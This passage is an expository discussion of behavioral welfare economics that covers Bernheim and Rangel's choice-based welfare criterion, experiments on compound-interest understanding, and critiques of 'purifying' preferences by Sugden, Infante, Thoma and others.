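Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* is the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. A criterion overrules choice if it ranks something on a menu above what the person chose from that menu in a situation that counts. A criterion that ranks nothing passes this test, but it is useless. Suppose another criterion ranks the apple above the bar and P* does not. Then the person must have chosen the bar with the apple available in some situation that counts, so the other criterion overrules that choice. Any criterion that passes the test can therefore rank only pairs that P* also ranks.

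In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim (2016) goes further and calls P* "the only game in town" for anyone who accepts three requirements. The criterion must not rank options in a circle, it must follow the person's choices where they all agree, and it must never overrule a choice admitted as evidence. A critic will probably question the last requirement, since it stops the planner from calling a choice a mistake once she has admitted it. Bernheim answers that the planner should already have excluded any mistakes she could identify.

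Refusing to overrule any choice can have strange results. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the alternatives are one other flavor or no jam, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavors. One could say that she is best off with nothing, since she chose it, or with strawberry, since she picks it whenever the decision is less overwhelming. P* allows both answers, so strawberry can count as best on a menu from which she never picks it.

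### Which choices to discard

Bernheim and Rangel want planners to give explicit reasons for discarding a choice. They reject going by what the person chooses most often, because people may choose best in a rare situation and because there is no natural way to count situations, since anyone can invent more variations on a frame. They also reject asking the person which of the conflicting choices should stand. The answer would be another choice, made at a particular time and in a particular state of mind, so it would add to the evidence without resolving the conflict.

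Bernheim's 2016 rule uses the first part of his two-part test for mistakes. It allows the planner to discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. Bernheim calls this misunderstanding characterization failure.

In his example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has misremembered what is in them and takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas, which she likes better than apples. She may also like pears better than apples, in which case she has the right box anyway. But if she would take the red box after looking inside both, taking the yellow one was a mistake, and a planner acting for her should pick the red one.

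The planner only needs to know that Norma forgot about the pears and what she would choose if she remembered, not that she expected bananas. This makes the rule easier to apply than Kőszegi and Rabin's method for the gambler, which has to recover the false belief itself. Norma's own words can help if they show a misunderstanding, as "I forgot there were pears in this box" does. Her saying "I really wish I had picked the red box" isn't evidence of one, because she may just feel differently now.

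Applied to the snacks, the rule may unexpectedly favor the chocolate bar. The worker knows what an apple and a chocolate bar are. If she misunderstands anything, it is probably how she will feel at half past four, and Bernheim and Rangel count a wrong forecast of consequences as a reason to discard a choice. Her forecast is more likely to be wrong when she orders after lunch, on a full stomach, than in the late afternoon, when she is about as hungry as she will be when the snack arrives. Read and van Leeuwen interpret the difference between their groups as a failure to imagine being more or less hungry. On that reading, the planner should discard the after-lunch order and rank the bar first.

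The worker may instead know that she will be hungry and order the apple to keep herself from eating the bar. To distinguish between these explanations, the planner would need to ask her after lunch how hungry she expects to be and how much she expects to want the bar. A planner who instead discards the afternoon order because chocolate is unhealthy is applying her own standard.

The researchers returned a week later and let everyone choose again. Of those who had ordered fruit for the late afternoon, 82 percent now took an unhealthy snack, while hardly anyone switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit. Some people would trust the advance order because temptation had less influence on it, while others would trust the later choice on the grounds that people appreciate food properly only when they are about to eat it. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same disagreement in general terms and conclude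 that the pattern of choices can't resolve it.

Bernheim sets a high standard for proving that someone misunderstood a choice. The economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that shoppers buy less when the posted price includes sales tax than when the store adds the tax at the register. Bernheim thinks this doesn't show that anybody overlooked the tax when it wasn't on the label, because the researchers also surveyed people leaving the store and found that they generally knew about it. Shoppers may have known the full price and disliked being reminded that some of it would go to the government.

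### Testing the rule with compound interest

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, ran an experiment on compound interest, which many people misunderstand. They asked each person to value investments described in two ways. The complex description might be $5 invested for 36 days at 2 percent a day, compounded daily, so that each day's interest also earns interest. The simple description gave only the payout and the date. The researchers didn't tell people that the two descriptions were equivalent.

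The payout is 5 × 1.02³⁶, or about $10.20. The paper's introduction mistakenly puts it at roughly $20. Someone who understands compound interest and applies it will value the payout equally under both descriptions, however she weighs money now against money later. If her values differ, Ambuehl and colleagues treat her value under the simple description as correct and use the size of the gap to measure how badly she decides when she sees the complex one.

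Suppose a man would pay $8 for an investment described simply and $6 for the same investment described in the complex way. If he sees the complex description and a price of $7, he turns down something worth $1 more to him than it costs. The most he can lose this way is $2, the gap between the two amounts. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere in a range that includes both amounts, his expected loss rises with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples it.

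Ambuehl and colleagues used this measure to evaluate lessons on compound interest that closely followed a popular book on investing. Only one of the two versions included practice problems with individual feedback. By the usual standards, both worked about equally well. People scored higher on a test of financial literacy and put higher values on investments that earn compound interest, which seemed to correct a common tendency to underestimate how fast such investments grow. But only the version with practice and feedback improved people's decisions on average. The other raised people's valuations whether or not they had been too low, so some people went from undervaluing the investments to overvaluing them, and those who had already overestimated growth became more wrong.

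Two further versions, both without practice, help to explain this. One kept the rhetoric, including a remark attributed to Albert Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe, but dropped most of the substance. It raised people's values about as much as the full lesson but did almost nothing for their test scores. The other, which had the substance without the rhetoric, raised test scores but had little effect on the values. So without practice, people learned some arithmetic, but their values seem to have changed mostly because of the rhetoric. A planner who only wanted people to value saving more highly would have judged that lesson a success.

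### Is the simple description the correct one?

Thoma, who criticizes most attempts to reconstruct preferences, endorses the approach as a whole. Sugden accepts that P* itself assumes nothing about hidden preferences, but he objects to the way the approach discards choices. His main example in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defense of his 2018 book, is the compound-interest experiment.

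Sugden points out that investment firms describe their funds in two ways. They may give the yearly return since 2012, or say what $1,000 invested in 2012 would be worth now. He compares these to two languages, neither more correct than the other, with compound interest as the rule for translating between them. A woman who can't translate may value the same investment differently in each. Her valuations are then inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one is wrong.

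Bernheim defended the experiment in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021). As Sugden quotes him, the method assumes only that the woman's "concerns are limited to the magnitudes of the immediate and delayed payoffs." Sugden replies that if she cares only about the cash, one could just as well say she cares only about the rate of return.

Sugden also doubts that someone without financial training values an investment by working out the payout and then deciding what it is worth today. If she doesn't think in those steps, it is hard to say what she believed about the payout, and therefore whether she was wrong. The researchers tested her knowledge of compound interest, but that doesn't show how she arrived at her value. Sugden calls it elitist to treat people's ignorance of the mathematics in theories of rational choice as evidence that they are making everyday mistakes.

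Bernheim seems to be right about the narrower point. The simple description gives the amount the woman can spend, $10.20, and she can work that out from a rate of 2 percent a day only if she can do the calculation. But a payout can also be hard to judge. If she wants to compare the investment with a savings account, she may need to know the rate, and her ignorance of compound interest could then distort the value she gives the simple description as well. Bernheim avoids this problem in his 2016 version of the example by assuming that the buyer's decision doesn't depend on market interest rates. Where that assumption fails, the case for trusting the simple description is weaker.

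### The cost of caution

Leaving some options unranked often does little harm. Bernheim imagines a man with two football tickets who would sell them for $50 under some frames but insist on $60 under others. The planner can conclude that using the tickets is worth between $50 and $60 to him, and can still approve a policy that secures them for him at a cost of $40.

Sometimes the range is surprisingly narrow. Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov studied default contribution rates in 401(k) plans, a common kind of American workplace pension. Workers behaved as if opting out of the default were extremely costly. An economist could count that cost in full, or attribute most of it to procrastination or inattention and count very little. The two approaches favored similar defaults, because only the workers who opt out bear the cost, and on average it is much lower for them than for those who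 stay.

The criterion does much worse when conflicts are widespread, and decisions that unfold over time can produce many of them. Suppose a woman gives anything that happens after today 95 percent of the weight she gives to something that happens today, and otherwise treats all future days alike. She knows she will feel the same way tomorrow. She may therefore lock in a small reward now, because she expects that she would later give up a larger one for some quick pleasure. Since she would choose the smaller reward in a situation like this, the larger one may not rank above it under P*.

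If every conceivable choice situation counts, Bernheim and Rangel's formula for such cases ranks one reward above another only when it is worth far more to her. If both rewards arrive in 30 days, one must be worth more than about 4.4 times as much as the other. If both arrive in a year, the ratio must exceed 100 million. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with saving for retirement. They can get much clearer answers by discarding decisions made in stages and keeping those in which she commits to a whole plan at once. For an ordinary lifetime budget, the best plan is then the one she would pick at the start, but this again depends on which decisions the planner discards.

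The inability to rank options when a person's choices conflict also weakens one of their theorems about markets. If every choice counts, firms maximize profit and the usual market failures are absent, then a competitive market is efficient however erratically its customers choose, meaning that no other feasible outcome beats the market's for everybody. The theorem offers limited reassurance, because the more erratically people choose, the fewer outcomes can beat any other.

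A pure nudge changes only the frame, so it can never count as an improvement under P* if every choice is included. Suppose a new cafeteria layout leads a man to take fruit instead of cake. He has now chosen each when the other was available, so P* ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel note that the welfare effect of changing an ancillary condition alone is always ambiguous. (A new default may change more than the frame if opting out takes real effort, since it changes who has to make that effort.) A planner who claims on the basis of choices that a pure nudge made someone better off must therefore have discarded some of those choices.

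Bernheim uses an example to show what would justify a nudge. Norman knows little about personal finance and saves nothing. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10 percent of his income, although they contain no useful information. Neither choice counts under Bernheim's rule, because in both cases Norman doesn't understand what his savings will buy him. Suppose an expert then explains the consequences of each savings rate without recommending one. Norman shows that he has understood and decides to save 8 percent, but he would choose 10 percent over nothing if those were the only options. Judged by these informed choices, the advertisements make him better off. But the planner can conclude this only if she knows what Norman would choose after the expert's explanation, and she will rarely know that about the people she nudges.

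## The objection that there is no rational agent inside us

A planner who doesn't know what Norman would choose after an expert's explanation could at least pay for the expert and find out. Infante and colleagues think planners often face a worse problem. A man they call Joe takes whichever the cafeteria puts in front, cake or fruit. Economists who purify preferences assume that one of these choices is a mistake and try to work out which, but there may be no answer, because Joe may have no settled preference between cake and fruit.

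### What purification assumes

Thaler and Sunstein promise to make people better off as judged by themselves. The preferences a planner reconstructs for Joe therefore have to be his own judgments about what is good for him, rather than facts about his cholesterol. A planner who already had an objective measure of Joe's welfare could apply it without looking for his latent preferences, meaning what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly.

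His judgments also have to stay the same when the display changes. The case for nudging Joe starts from the fact that his choices depend on the display, and if his latent preferences depended on it too, the planner couldn't use them to choose a display. And his preferences have to be complete, at least for the foods on the counter, because she can't use them to decide whether to put cake or fruit in front if they don't rank one against the other.

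Joe can't rank cake and fruit by price alone, as he could energy tariffs, so if he has a consistent ranking of them, it must come from his own reasoning. That reasoning would have to lead him to the same answer wherever the cake was placed, even if he rarely follows it through.

According to Infante and colleagues, the economists who rely on this reasoning never describe it. Thaler and Sunstein list the faults it would be free of, such as limited attention and weak self-control, but not the steps it would take. The standard theory of rational choice doesn't describe it either. It sets conditions that preferences must meet, such as not running in a circle, but doesn't explain how anyone comes to prefer tea to coffee.

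Psychologists can explain why Joe takes the cake. A prominent display draws his attention to it, and he gives more weight to whatever he attends to. They explain his choice of fruit in the same way. In *‘On the Econ within’*, a reply to a critic, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that calling one distribution of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to this explanation. Kahneman had made a related complaint in 1996, that consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones do.

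Economists who purify preferences proceed as if Joe had a second, perfectly rational person inside him, enclosed in a psychological shell that gives that person poor information and carries out his decisions badly. Infante and colleagues call this person the inner rational agent. They argue that economists credit Joe with a capacity to form consistent judgments whenever nothing interferes, but have given no evidence that he has it. They don't claim that anyone literally believes in the inner agent. Thaler and Sunstein mock textbook economists for assuming that people are "Econs," who always think and choose well. According to Infante and colleagues, behavioral welfare economists still treat people as Econs, but as faulty ones.

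An explanation can leave out the word "error" even when somebody has made one, so one part of the argument proves less than it may seem to. Psychologists might use the same theory of memory to explain why one child thinks 7 × 8 is 54 and another thinks it is 56, but 54 is still wrong. We can call it wrong because the rules of arithmetic don't depend on what either child thinks. For cake and fruit, however, the only standard that "as judged by themselves" allows is Joe's own error-free judgment, and whether he has one is in dispute.

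### A reasoner without limits

Thaler and Sunstein remark that the people they know don't think like Einstein or have the willpower of Gandhi. Readers may conclude that this is why people choose inconsistently. To test that conclusion, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory, and knows every published fact. He is otherwise identical to Joe, including in his feelings. Joe takes whichever dish is displayed more prominently, and would even pay a little extra for it. Infante and colleagues ask whether SuperReasoner would do the same.

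SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If some formula combined these facts into a single correct answer, he could calculate it. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Suppose, then, that everything he knows and cares about leaves cake and fruit unranked. He still feels drawn to the dish in front, as Joe does. His self-control would let him resist the cake if he had concluded that the fruit was better, but he hasn't. He can take the cake today, and the fruit tomorrow when the director has moved it to the front, without breaking any rule of reasoning.

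If that is right, a person with none of Joe's limitations can still choose as inconsistently as Joe does, so the planner can't treat the inconsistency as proof that Joe reasoned badly.

The story has a weak spot, because SuperReasoner has unlimited attention and displays seem to influence people largely through theirs. If Joe takes the cake because he never saw the fruit, SuperReasoner won't copy him. Infante and colleagues assume that SuperReasoner feels the same pull as Joe, which is plausible if a good position makes cake more tempting even to someone who has noticed everything on the counter. Their argument doesn't need this assumption, because a SuperReasoner who felt no pull would still have no ranking of the two dishes. He might toss a coin, and the director would learn nothing from him about which dish to put first.

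A defender of purification could insist that a fully rational person must rank every pair of options. Economists often support such requirements with the money pump. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink he started with and less money. But a person can avoid this loss without ranking anything. Infante and colleagues give the example of someone who refuses every exchange, whatever she owns. She can't lose money through swaps, even though no single ranking of the goods fits her behavior.

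Even if reason required a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap by making up a preference, arbitrarily if necessary. The planner cannot discover what an imaginary person would make up. Even if she could, it would be hard to argue that Joe had held this preference all along.

### What counts as the same option

Joe may not even be inconsistent from his own point of view. The economist Michael Bacharach pointed out that people can represent the same decision in different ways. One day Joe may see a choice between the cake at the front and the apple at the back, and prefer the cake. Another day he may see a choice between the apple at the front and the cake at the back, and prefer the apple. If these are four different options to him, his preferences conflict only for a theorist who has decided that each food is the same option in either position. Bacharach argued that decision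 theory has no rule for deciding which options are the same.

Bernheim and Rangel do offer a rule, which is to ask whether a feature stays the same when the planner takes over the decision. She can use it to identify which descriptions she can work with, but it doesn't show that Joe is wrong to use others.

Still, if asked whether cake is better to eat when it is nearer the till, Joe would probably say no. Hausman, in his 2012 book on preference and welfare, defines a preference as a ranking based on everything the person takes to bear on how much he values the options. If Joe agrees that position has no bearing, he can't in this sense prefer cake only when it is in front. Infante and colleagues grant this, so they don't rest their case on Bacharach. Hausman's definition rules out a preference that changes with the display, but it doesn't guarantee that Joe has a preference at all. Hausman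 denies that sound reasoning must produce a complete ranking.

### Why System 2 is not the missing agent

Many psychologists divide thinking into two systems. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when a driver brakes for a dog, and System 2 is slow and reflective, as when a diner works out a tip. Thaler and Sunstein organize much of their discussion in *Nudge* around this division. One might naturally identify System 2 with the inner rational agent and System 1 with the shell around him.

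But slow thinking need not lead to a consistent ranking. If Joe thinks about cake and fruit for an hour, he may only come to understand better why he finds it hard to decide. Infante and colleagues add an argument from evolution. System 1 is older, so it must once have been able to produce reasonably successful behavior without help. System 2 came later, and Kahneman describes it as something System 1 calls on when it runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason why it should be able to make every decision by itself.

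Some economists have built models in which a far-sighted self struggles with a short-sighted or automatic one. Infante and colleagues accept that this may be a reasonable picture of a drug user who keeps trying to quit and failing. They are more skeptical of the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's use of such a model to explain why students turn down risky gambles in the laboratory. In that model, the typical student is cautious because she has deliberately limited her access to cash to stop herself from overspending. The difference seems to be that the drug user's repeated attempts to quit show which self he sides with, while most people who choose inconsistently have given no such evidence.

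### How Savage changed his mind

The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard formulations, is a real example of an expert purifying his own preferences. When he first saw the Allais puzzle, he chose, as many people do, the sure $500,000 in the first problem and the 10 percent chance of $2.5 million in the second. Together, these choices violated his own axioms. He then redescribed the four gambles as draws from a set of 100 numbered tickets.

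| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2.5 million | $0 |

The first problem is a choice between Gambles 1 and 2, and the second between Gambles 3 and 4. Within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either gamble, so Savage concluded that they shouldn't affect his decision. For the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Both problems therefore came down to whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He found that he wouldn't, so he kept Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

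Infante and colleagues examine that last step. Savage had imagined a third problem, a choice between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, and asked himself which he preferred. His answer was another inclination, which agreed with one of his earlier choices and conflicted with the other. He trusted it more and let it decide. There was nothing wrong with that, but his axioms didn't require it. They ruled out keeping both of his original choices without determining which one he should give up.

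Someone else could reflect just as carefully and reach the opposite conclusion. She might look at the second problem, decide that the difference between a 10 percent chance and an 11 percent chance is too small to matter next to an extra $2 million, and conclude that she had been too timid in the first. Savage wrote that such cases call for reflection and that deduction is seldom of much use. A planner who knows only Savage's two original answers can't work out which one he would change after reflection.

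The same case also casts doubt on the correction that Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed for the unconscious patient. People who make the Allais choices give extra weight to the step from a 99 percent chance to certainty. The method removes this extra weight, as if these people had misjudged the odds. They do choose as though they held a false belief about the odds, but they don't hold one, because the researcher has just stated the odds and they would repeat them correctly if asked.

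Bleichrodt and colleagues concede that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, and they defend their method partly as the best available when a doctor has to act on rough data. Infante and colleagues don't object to that defense. They compare the doctor to an economist whose model of unemployment gives every job seeker one home address. Some people have two homes and some have none, so the economist has to assign their addresses somewhat arbitrarily. His model may be useful, but it doesn't show where these people really live.

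### Joe in front of the mirror

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. He also distinguishes his view from that of the behavioral economists being criticized, since he treats preferences as evidence about well-being and denies that well-being consists in satisfying them.

Hausman's main example is a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. It seems clear that he cares more about his health and appearance than about sweets, and would therefore prefer fruit if he weren't making a mistake. Hausman argues that we can say this using only ordinary facts about Joe, without assuming a rational agent inside him.

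Infante and colleagues respond by describing more of what Joe believes. He also thinks that small pleasures matter. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but thinks one can be too much of a slave to them. In the cafeteria he has to decide whether this is an occasion for resolve or for spontaneity. Hungry and with the cake in front of him, he chooses spontaneity. Later, when he is no longer hungry, he notices his waistline in a mirror and regrets the cake. But if he had left home with too little money and had to take the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that just as much at the counter.

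To side with the Joe at the mirror, the planner needs grounds for thinking that he reasons well there and badly in the cafeteria. One supporter of behavioral welfare economics suggested asking Joe which setting best represents his true self. But Joe may give one answer at the mirror and another in the cafeteria.

Hausman also proposed experiments that present the options without bias, but researchers have found it hard to say what an unbiased presentation would be. They can ask people to choose between two options, or ask what each option is worth to them in money. Neither question looks biased, but for some kinds of options the two methods systematically produce opposite rankings, which psychologists call preference reversal.

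Hausman's example is better than this exchange makes it look. Infante and colleagues get their result by having Joe regret both cake and fruit, but some people regret only one. If a man regretted cake at the mirror, at his desk and on his way out of the cafeteria, and never regretted fruit, a planner would have good evidence that cake is a mistake for him, and she could use it without imagining an inner agent. But she would need this evidence about the people she is nudging, and she can't get it from the fact that they take whatever food is in front.

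### Actual or merely imaginary

Thoma accepts much of the critique and restates it as a dilemma about what kind of thing a latent preference is. If it is a state of mind that Joe has now, then he acts against his own better judgment at least once whenever he chooses inconsistently. That describes a smoker who lights up while wishing he wouldn't, but it can't plausibly describe everyone who makes the Allais choices, since many of them see nothing wrong with either choice.

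If a latent preference is instead only what Joe would want under better conditions, it may have little to do with his interests now. Thoma imagines that if she knew everything publicly available, she would lose all desire to read and learn, but it doesn't follow that she has no interest in learning today.

The philosopher Lukas Beck accepts that purified preferences are hypothetical but argues that they can still be useful. He relies on structural rationality, which depends on whether a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however he came by them. Joe's purified preferences are those he would have if his attitudes changed just enough to fit together. Suppose he intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and still intends to eat the cake. If he changes the last intention, the conflict disappears and he prefers fruit. Beck thinks the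 preferences Joe would then have can be good evidence of what is good for him as he actually is.

Beck does get rid of the inner agent. Joe doesn't need a hidden capacity for perfect reasoning, because the standard concerns how his attitudes fit together, not how he formed them. But Joe could also remove the clash by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which is a single change too. Beck grants that such ties can occur and would break them with common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. The planner would then be settling the matter with information about people in general rather than with Joe's own attitudes.

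The example also depends on what Joe believes. Few people think that one slice of cake will ruin their health. If Joe does not believe this, he can intend to stay healthy and eat the cake without any inconsistency in his attitudes.

Thoma has a different way out of the dilemma. People seldom have a ready-made ranking of snacks, but they do have desires about the features of snacks, such as taste, price and healthiness, and they form a preference from these desires when they have to choose. A preference can then be mistaken by the person's own standards, as the vegetarian's was when she turned down the mince pie. The preference she would have formed with the right information is hypothetical, but she already has the desires behind it.

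This still allows factual mistakes to be corrected, but a person's desires may not determine a complete ranking of the options. One snack may be healthy and tasty but expensive, another tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and a third cheap and healthy but bland. Thoma thinks there will often be no uniquely correct way to trade these features off, which is why she sides with Bernheim and Rangel.

### Precise measures of imprecise people

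Thoma (2026) develops this point in *The precision fallacy*. She grants that expected utility theory is correct and that people ought to have complete and consistent preferences, but argues that purification still fails for people whose desires are vague or who haven't settled how much each desire should count.

Her examples come from looking for a flat. Suppose someone compares three equally expensive flats by counting which of each pair has more advantages.

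| | Size | Commute | Distance to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so a sensible-looking rule has given her circular preferences. She ought to break the circle somewhere, but she may have no attitude that determines where.

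Thoma shows why a person who can't decide between two flats, C and D, need not be indifferent between them. Suppose the building with flat D has flats of every size, and the biggest is clearly better than C. If the flat hunter's preferences were complete and consistent, there would be an exact size at which a flat in that building became better than C. Most people have no such size in mind, and how strongly they care about space or commuting doesn't imply one. The theory requires the flat hunter to settle on a size but doesn't specify which. Until she does, Thoma argues, there is a range of flats for which no fact settles whether they would be better for her than C.

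The precision fallacy is to reason that since people ought to have precise preferences, an economist can measure their welfare precisely. The inference fails because people may not have the preferences they ought to have. Similarly, if a couple ought to set a wedding date but hasn't, a guest who books a flight for a particular day is guessing.

In practice, the fallacy causes two problems. A planner may correct people who weren't acting against their interests, since someone who wavers between two flats without losing anything does herself no harm. The planner also has to fill the gaps, and she is likely to do so in a way that reflects her own values. Thoma suspects that this is why nudgers tend to assume that people truly prefer the healthier snack, and why Bleichrodt and colleagues treat patients as neutral about risk. Thoma doesn't think planners are always wrong to bring in such values,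 but she wants them to do it openly and under democratic control.

### Does context reach all the way down?

Sugden welcomes Thoma's support but thinks she leaves the main question unanswered. She says Joe's ideal reasoning should start from his present desires, but she doesn't describe the reasoning. Those desires may also be no more stable than his choices, a possibility Sugden describes by saying that context-dependence "goes all the way down." What matters to Joe may itself depend on momentary cues, so that pleasure really does matter more to him at the counter and health matters more at the mirror.

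He cites Kahneman's finding that people judging their own lives exaggerate the importance of whatever they happen to be thinking about, so their overall satisfaction with life can depend on which part of it a question brings to mind. This is also a difficulty for planners who hope to avoid the problem by measuring happiness, because much of the data on happiness consists of such judgments.

How serious this problem is depends on how far a person's concerns shift. Suppose Joe scores foods from 0 to 10 for pleasure and for health, and takes a weighted average of the two scores. He gives health a weight of 0.4 at the counter and 0.6 at the mirror.

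| Food | Pleasure | Health | Total at the counter | Total at the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Apple | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Stale biscuit | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Cake scores higher at the counter, but the apple does at the mirror. An economist could assume that Joe has a true weight for health, say 0.55, and that his surroundings distort it. With that weight, the apple scores 6.2 and the cake 5.6. The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer have a model of this type, in which a consumer has constant weights for a product's features but gives too much weight to whatever stands out. The model may predict purchases well, but if Sugden is right, the constant weight describes nothing in Joe, who has only the weights he uses at the counter and at the mirror.

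But the biscuit loses in both places, so a planner who knows only that Joe's weight for health stays between 0.4 and 0.6 can safely keep biscuits off his tray. The findings on life satisfaction show that attention changes how much things seem to matter, but not that people's concerns change without limit, and a planner can use whatever stays fixed.

### Obvious errors

Sunstein (2021) replies impatiently in *Voluntary agreements* that when people lack information or suffer from behavioral biases, there is reason to help them, possibly with nudges, mandates or bans. He sees no need for a theory of latent preferences to justify this help. If a shopper buys an apple thinking it is an orange, or a driver buys a car for safety features it doesn't have, anyone can see that something has gone wrong.

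He also accuses his critics of "explainawaytion," Matthew Rabin's word for the habit of inventing a rational motive for every foolish act. The accusation has some merit, because a clever enough economist can always find a reason why someone might have wanted to make a bad choice, such as paying too much for electricity.

Sugden finds the reply frustrating, since he was criticizing what behavioral economists had actually written about error and welfare when they explained their recommendations. He also thinks the charge doesn't apply to his argument. He claims that Joe's thoughts about what matters are as changeable as his choices. He doesn't claim that Joe has a subtle and well-ordered preference for cake, because that would only bring back the inner rational agent with different tastes.

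Sunstein is right about the apple and the car, and Sugden accepts that correcting such mistakes may be harmless, as when Norma forgot which box held the pears. In each case an outsider can check a fact that the person got wrong. Joe, however, knows what cake is, so he hasn't made a mistake of this kind. Sunstein can't assume that cases like Joe's are as obvious as the apple and the car, and the cafeteria, his and Thaler's favorite example, is a case like Joe's.

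Many real cases mix the two. A woman may refuse a vaccine because she falsely believes that she never gets sick. A doctor can correct that belief, but whether she would then want the vaccine depends on how she weighs a small risk of illness against her dislike of needles. The doctor may not know how she weighs them until after telling her the facts and asking.

### The impossibility result

Lecouteux, one of the three original critics, later tried to state the difficulty in terms of axioms. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a working paper for the French research group GREDEG, identify four axioms behind the ways in which economists define welfare. Roughly, they are:

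- **Normative individualism:** a person's welfare depends on that person's own preferences.
- **Behavioral context-independence:** people's actual choices don't change with the context.
- **Normative context-independence:** the preferences that count for welfare don't change with the context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** what people choose determines which preferences count.

Joe's case shows how these axioms can conflict. He violates the second axiom, since he takes cake from one counter and fruit from the other. If the planner keeps consumer sovereignty by respecting both choices, the preferences that count change with the display, and she gives up the third axiom. If she keeps the third, she needs one ranking for both counters and must overrule one of his choices. She could keep all four axioms for someone whose choices never changed with the context.

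Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that approaches differ mainly in which of the last two axioms they use to infer welfare from choices. Purification requires normative context-independence, which is hard to justify for people whose behavior depends on context. Although the subtitle of their paper refers to an impossibility result, they conclude only that it might be impossible to find a general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones. That leaves room for success in particular cases, such as energy tariffs.

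### Missing, incomplete or unknown

Critics who say that a planner can't find Joe's true preference between cake and fruit may mean that he has one but she has no way to learn it, in which case better experiments might help her. Hausman took this to be part of the critique, but Infante and colleagues reply that their objection is different, since SuperReasoner has all the information there is and still can't rank the dishes.

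They may mean instead that Joe's preferences are incomplete. He has real preferences for fresh cake over stale and for low prices over high ones, but none between fresh cake and fruit. The SuperReasoner argument and Thoma's flats support this claim best. It requires only that some things people care about have no fixed rate of exchange between them, which most people will recognize from their own decisions.

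The most radical claim is that stable true preferences don't exist at all. Infante and colleagues don't go that far. They conclude that there is "no general reason to expect" context-independent latent preferences to exist, which puts the burden of proof on the planner but doesn't show that she can never meet it. A vegetarian's preference for food without meat presumably stays the same however the cafeteria counter is arranged. To establish the radical claim, Sugden would have to show that nearly everything people care about shifts with their surroundings, and the evidence he cites falls well short of that.

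If Joe has a hidden preference for cake, the cafeteria director harms him a little each time she steers him to the fruit. If he has no preference between them, putting the fruit first neither harms nor benefits him by his own standards. She may still put it first because fruit is better for his heart, as long as she admits that this is her reason and not his.

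## Judging policies by opportunity instead of preferences

If Joe has no true preference between cake and fruit, an economist can't decide where the director should put them by asking which he truly prefers. Sugden thinks economists should stop asking that question. *The community of advantage* (Sugden, 2019), which summarizes his 2018 book of the same name, proposes judging policies by the options they give people, whatever people then do with those options. Sugden also wants economists to stop addressing their recommendations to a planner, and much of his case against paternalism depends on this.

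### Talking to citizens

Most economists write as if a benevolent autocrat were listening. Some philosophers imagine an assembly of moral agents trying to decide what is good for people. Sugden thinks both are looking for a "view from nowhere," an impartial view of what is good for people that isn't any actual person's view of her own good.

Sugden follows the economist James Buchanan in taking a contractarian approach instead. A contractarian economist advises citizens, as individuals, on agreements that would benefit all of them. She has to show each citizen that an agreement serves his interests as he sees them.

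This is why Sugden thinks a contractarian can't be a paternalist. An economist advising the director can coherently recommend taking cake off the menu for Joe's sake, even if Joe objects. If she advises Joe, she can tell him about heart disease and suggest the fruit. But if he listens and still wants to be able to buy cake, she can't tell him that a ban serves his interests as he sees them. Sugden objects that a paternalistic proposal "is not properly addressed," because it is made to a self-appointed guardian instead of the person whose choice is at stake.

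### More options, whatever you want

A contractarian needs a standard of individual interest that people with inconsistent preferences could accept. Sugden proposes the opportunity criterion, under which more opportunity is better for a person than less. One set of options offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set and also something the person might want to choose. An option meets this condition if she could plausibly want it, so the economist doesn't need to know what she actually prefers.

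| Counter | Dishes |
|---|---|
| A | Cake, apple |
| B | Cake, apple, soup |
| C | Apple, soup, salad |

Counter B is better for Joe than counter A because it has everything on A and soup as well. This holds even though he takes cake on some days and the apple on others. Counter C has no cake, so the criterion can't rank it against A or B, and it still couldn't if C had fifty more dishes but no cake.

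If cake counts as the same dish wherever it is displayed, moving it to the back doesn't change Joe's options, so by the opportunity criterion he is neither better nor worse off. A director who has to put something first will need another reason for her choice.

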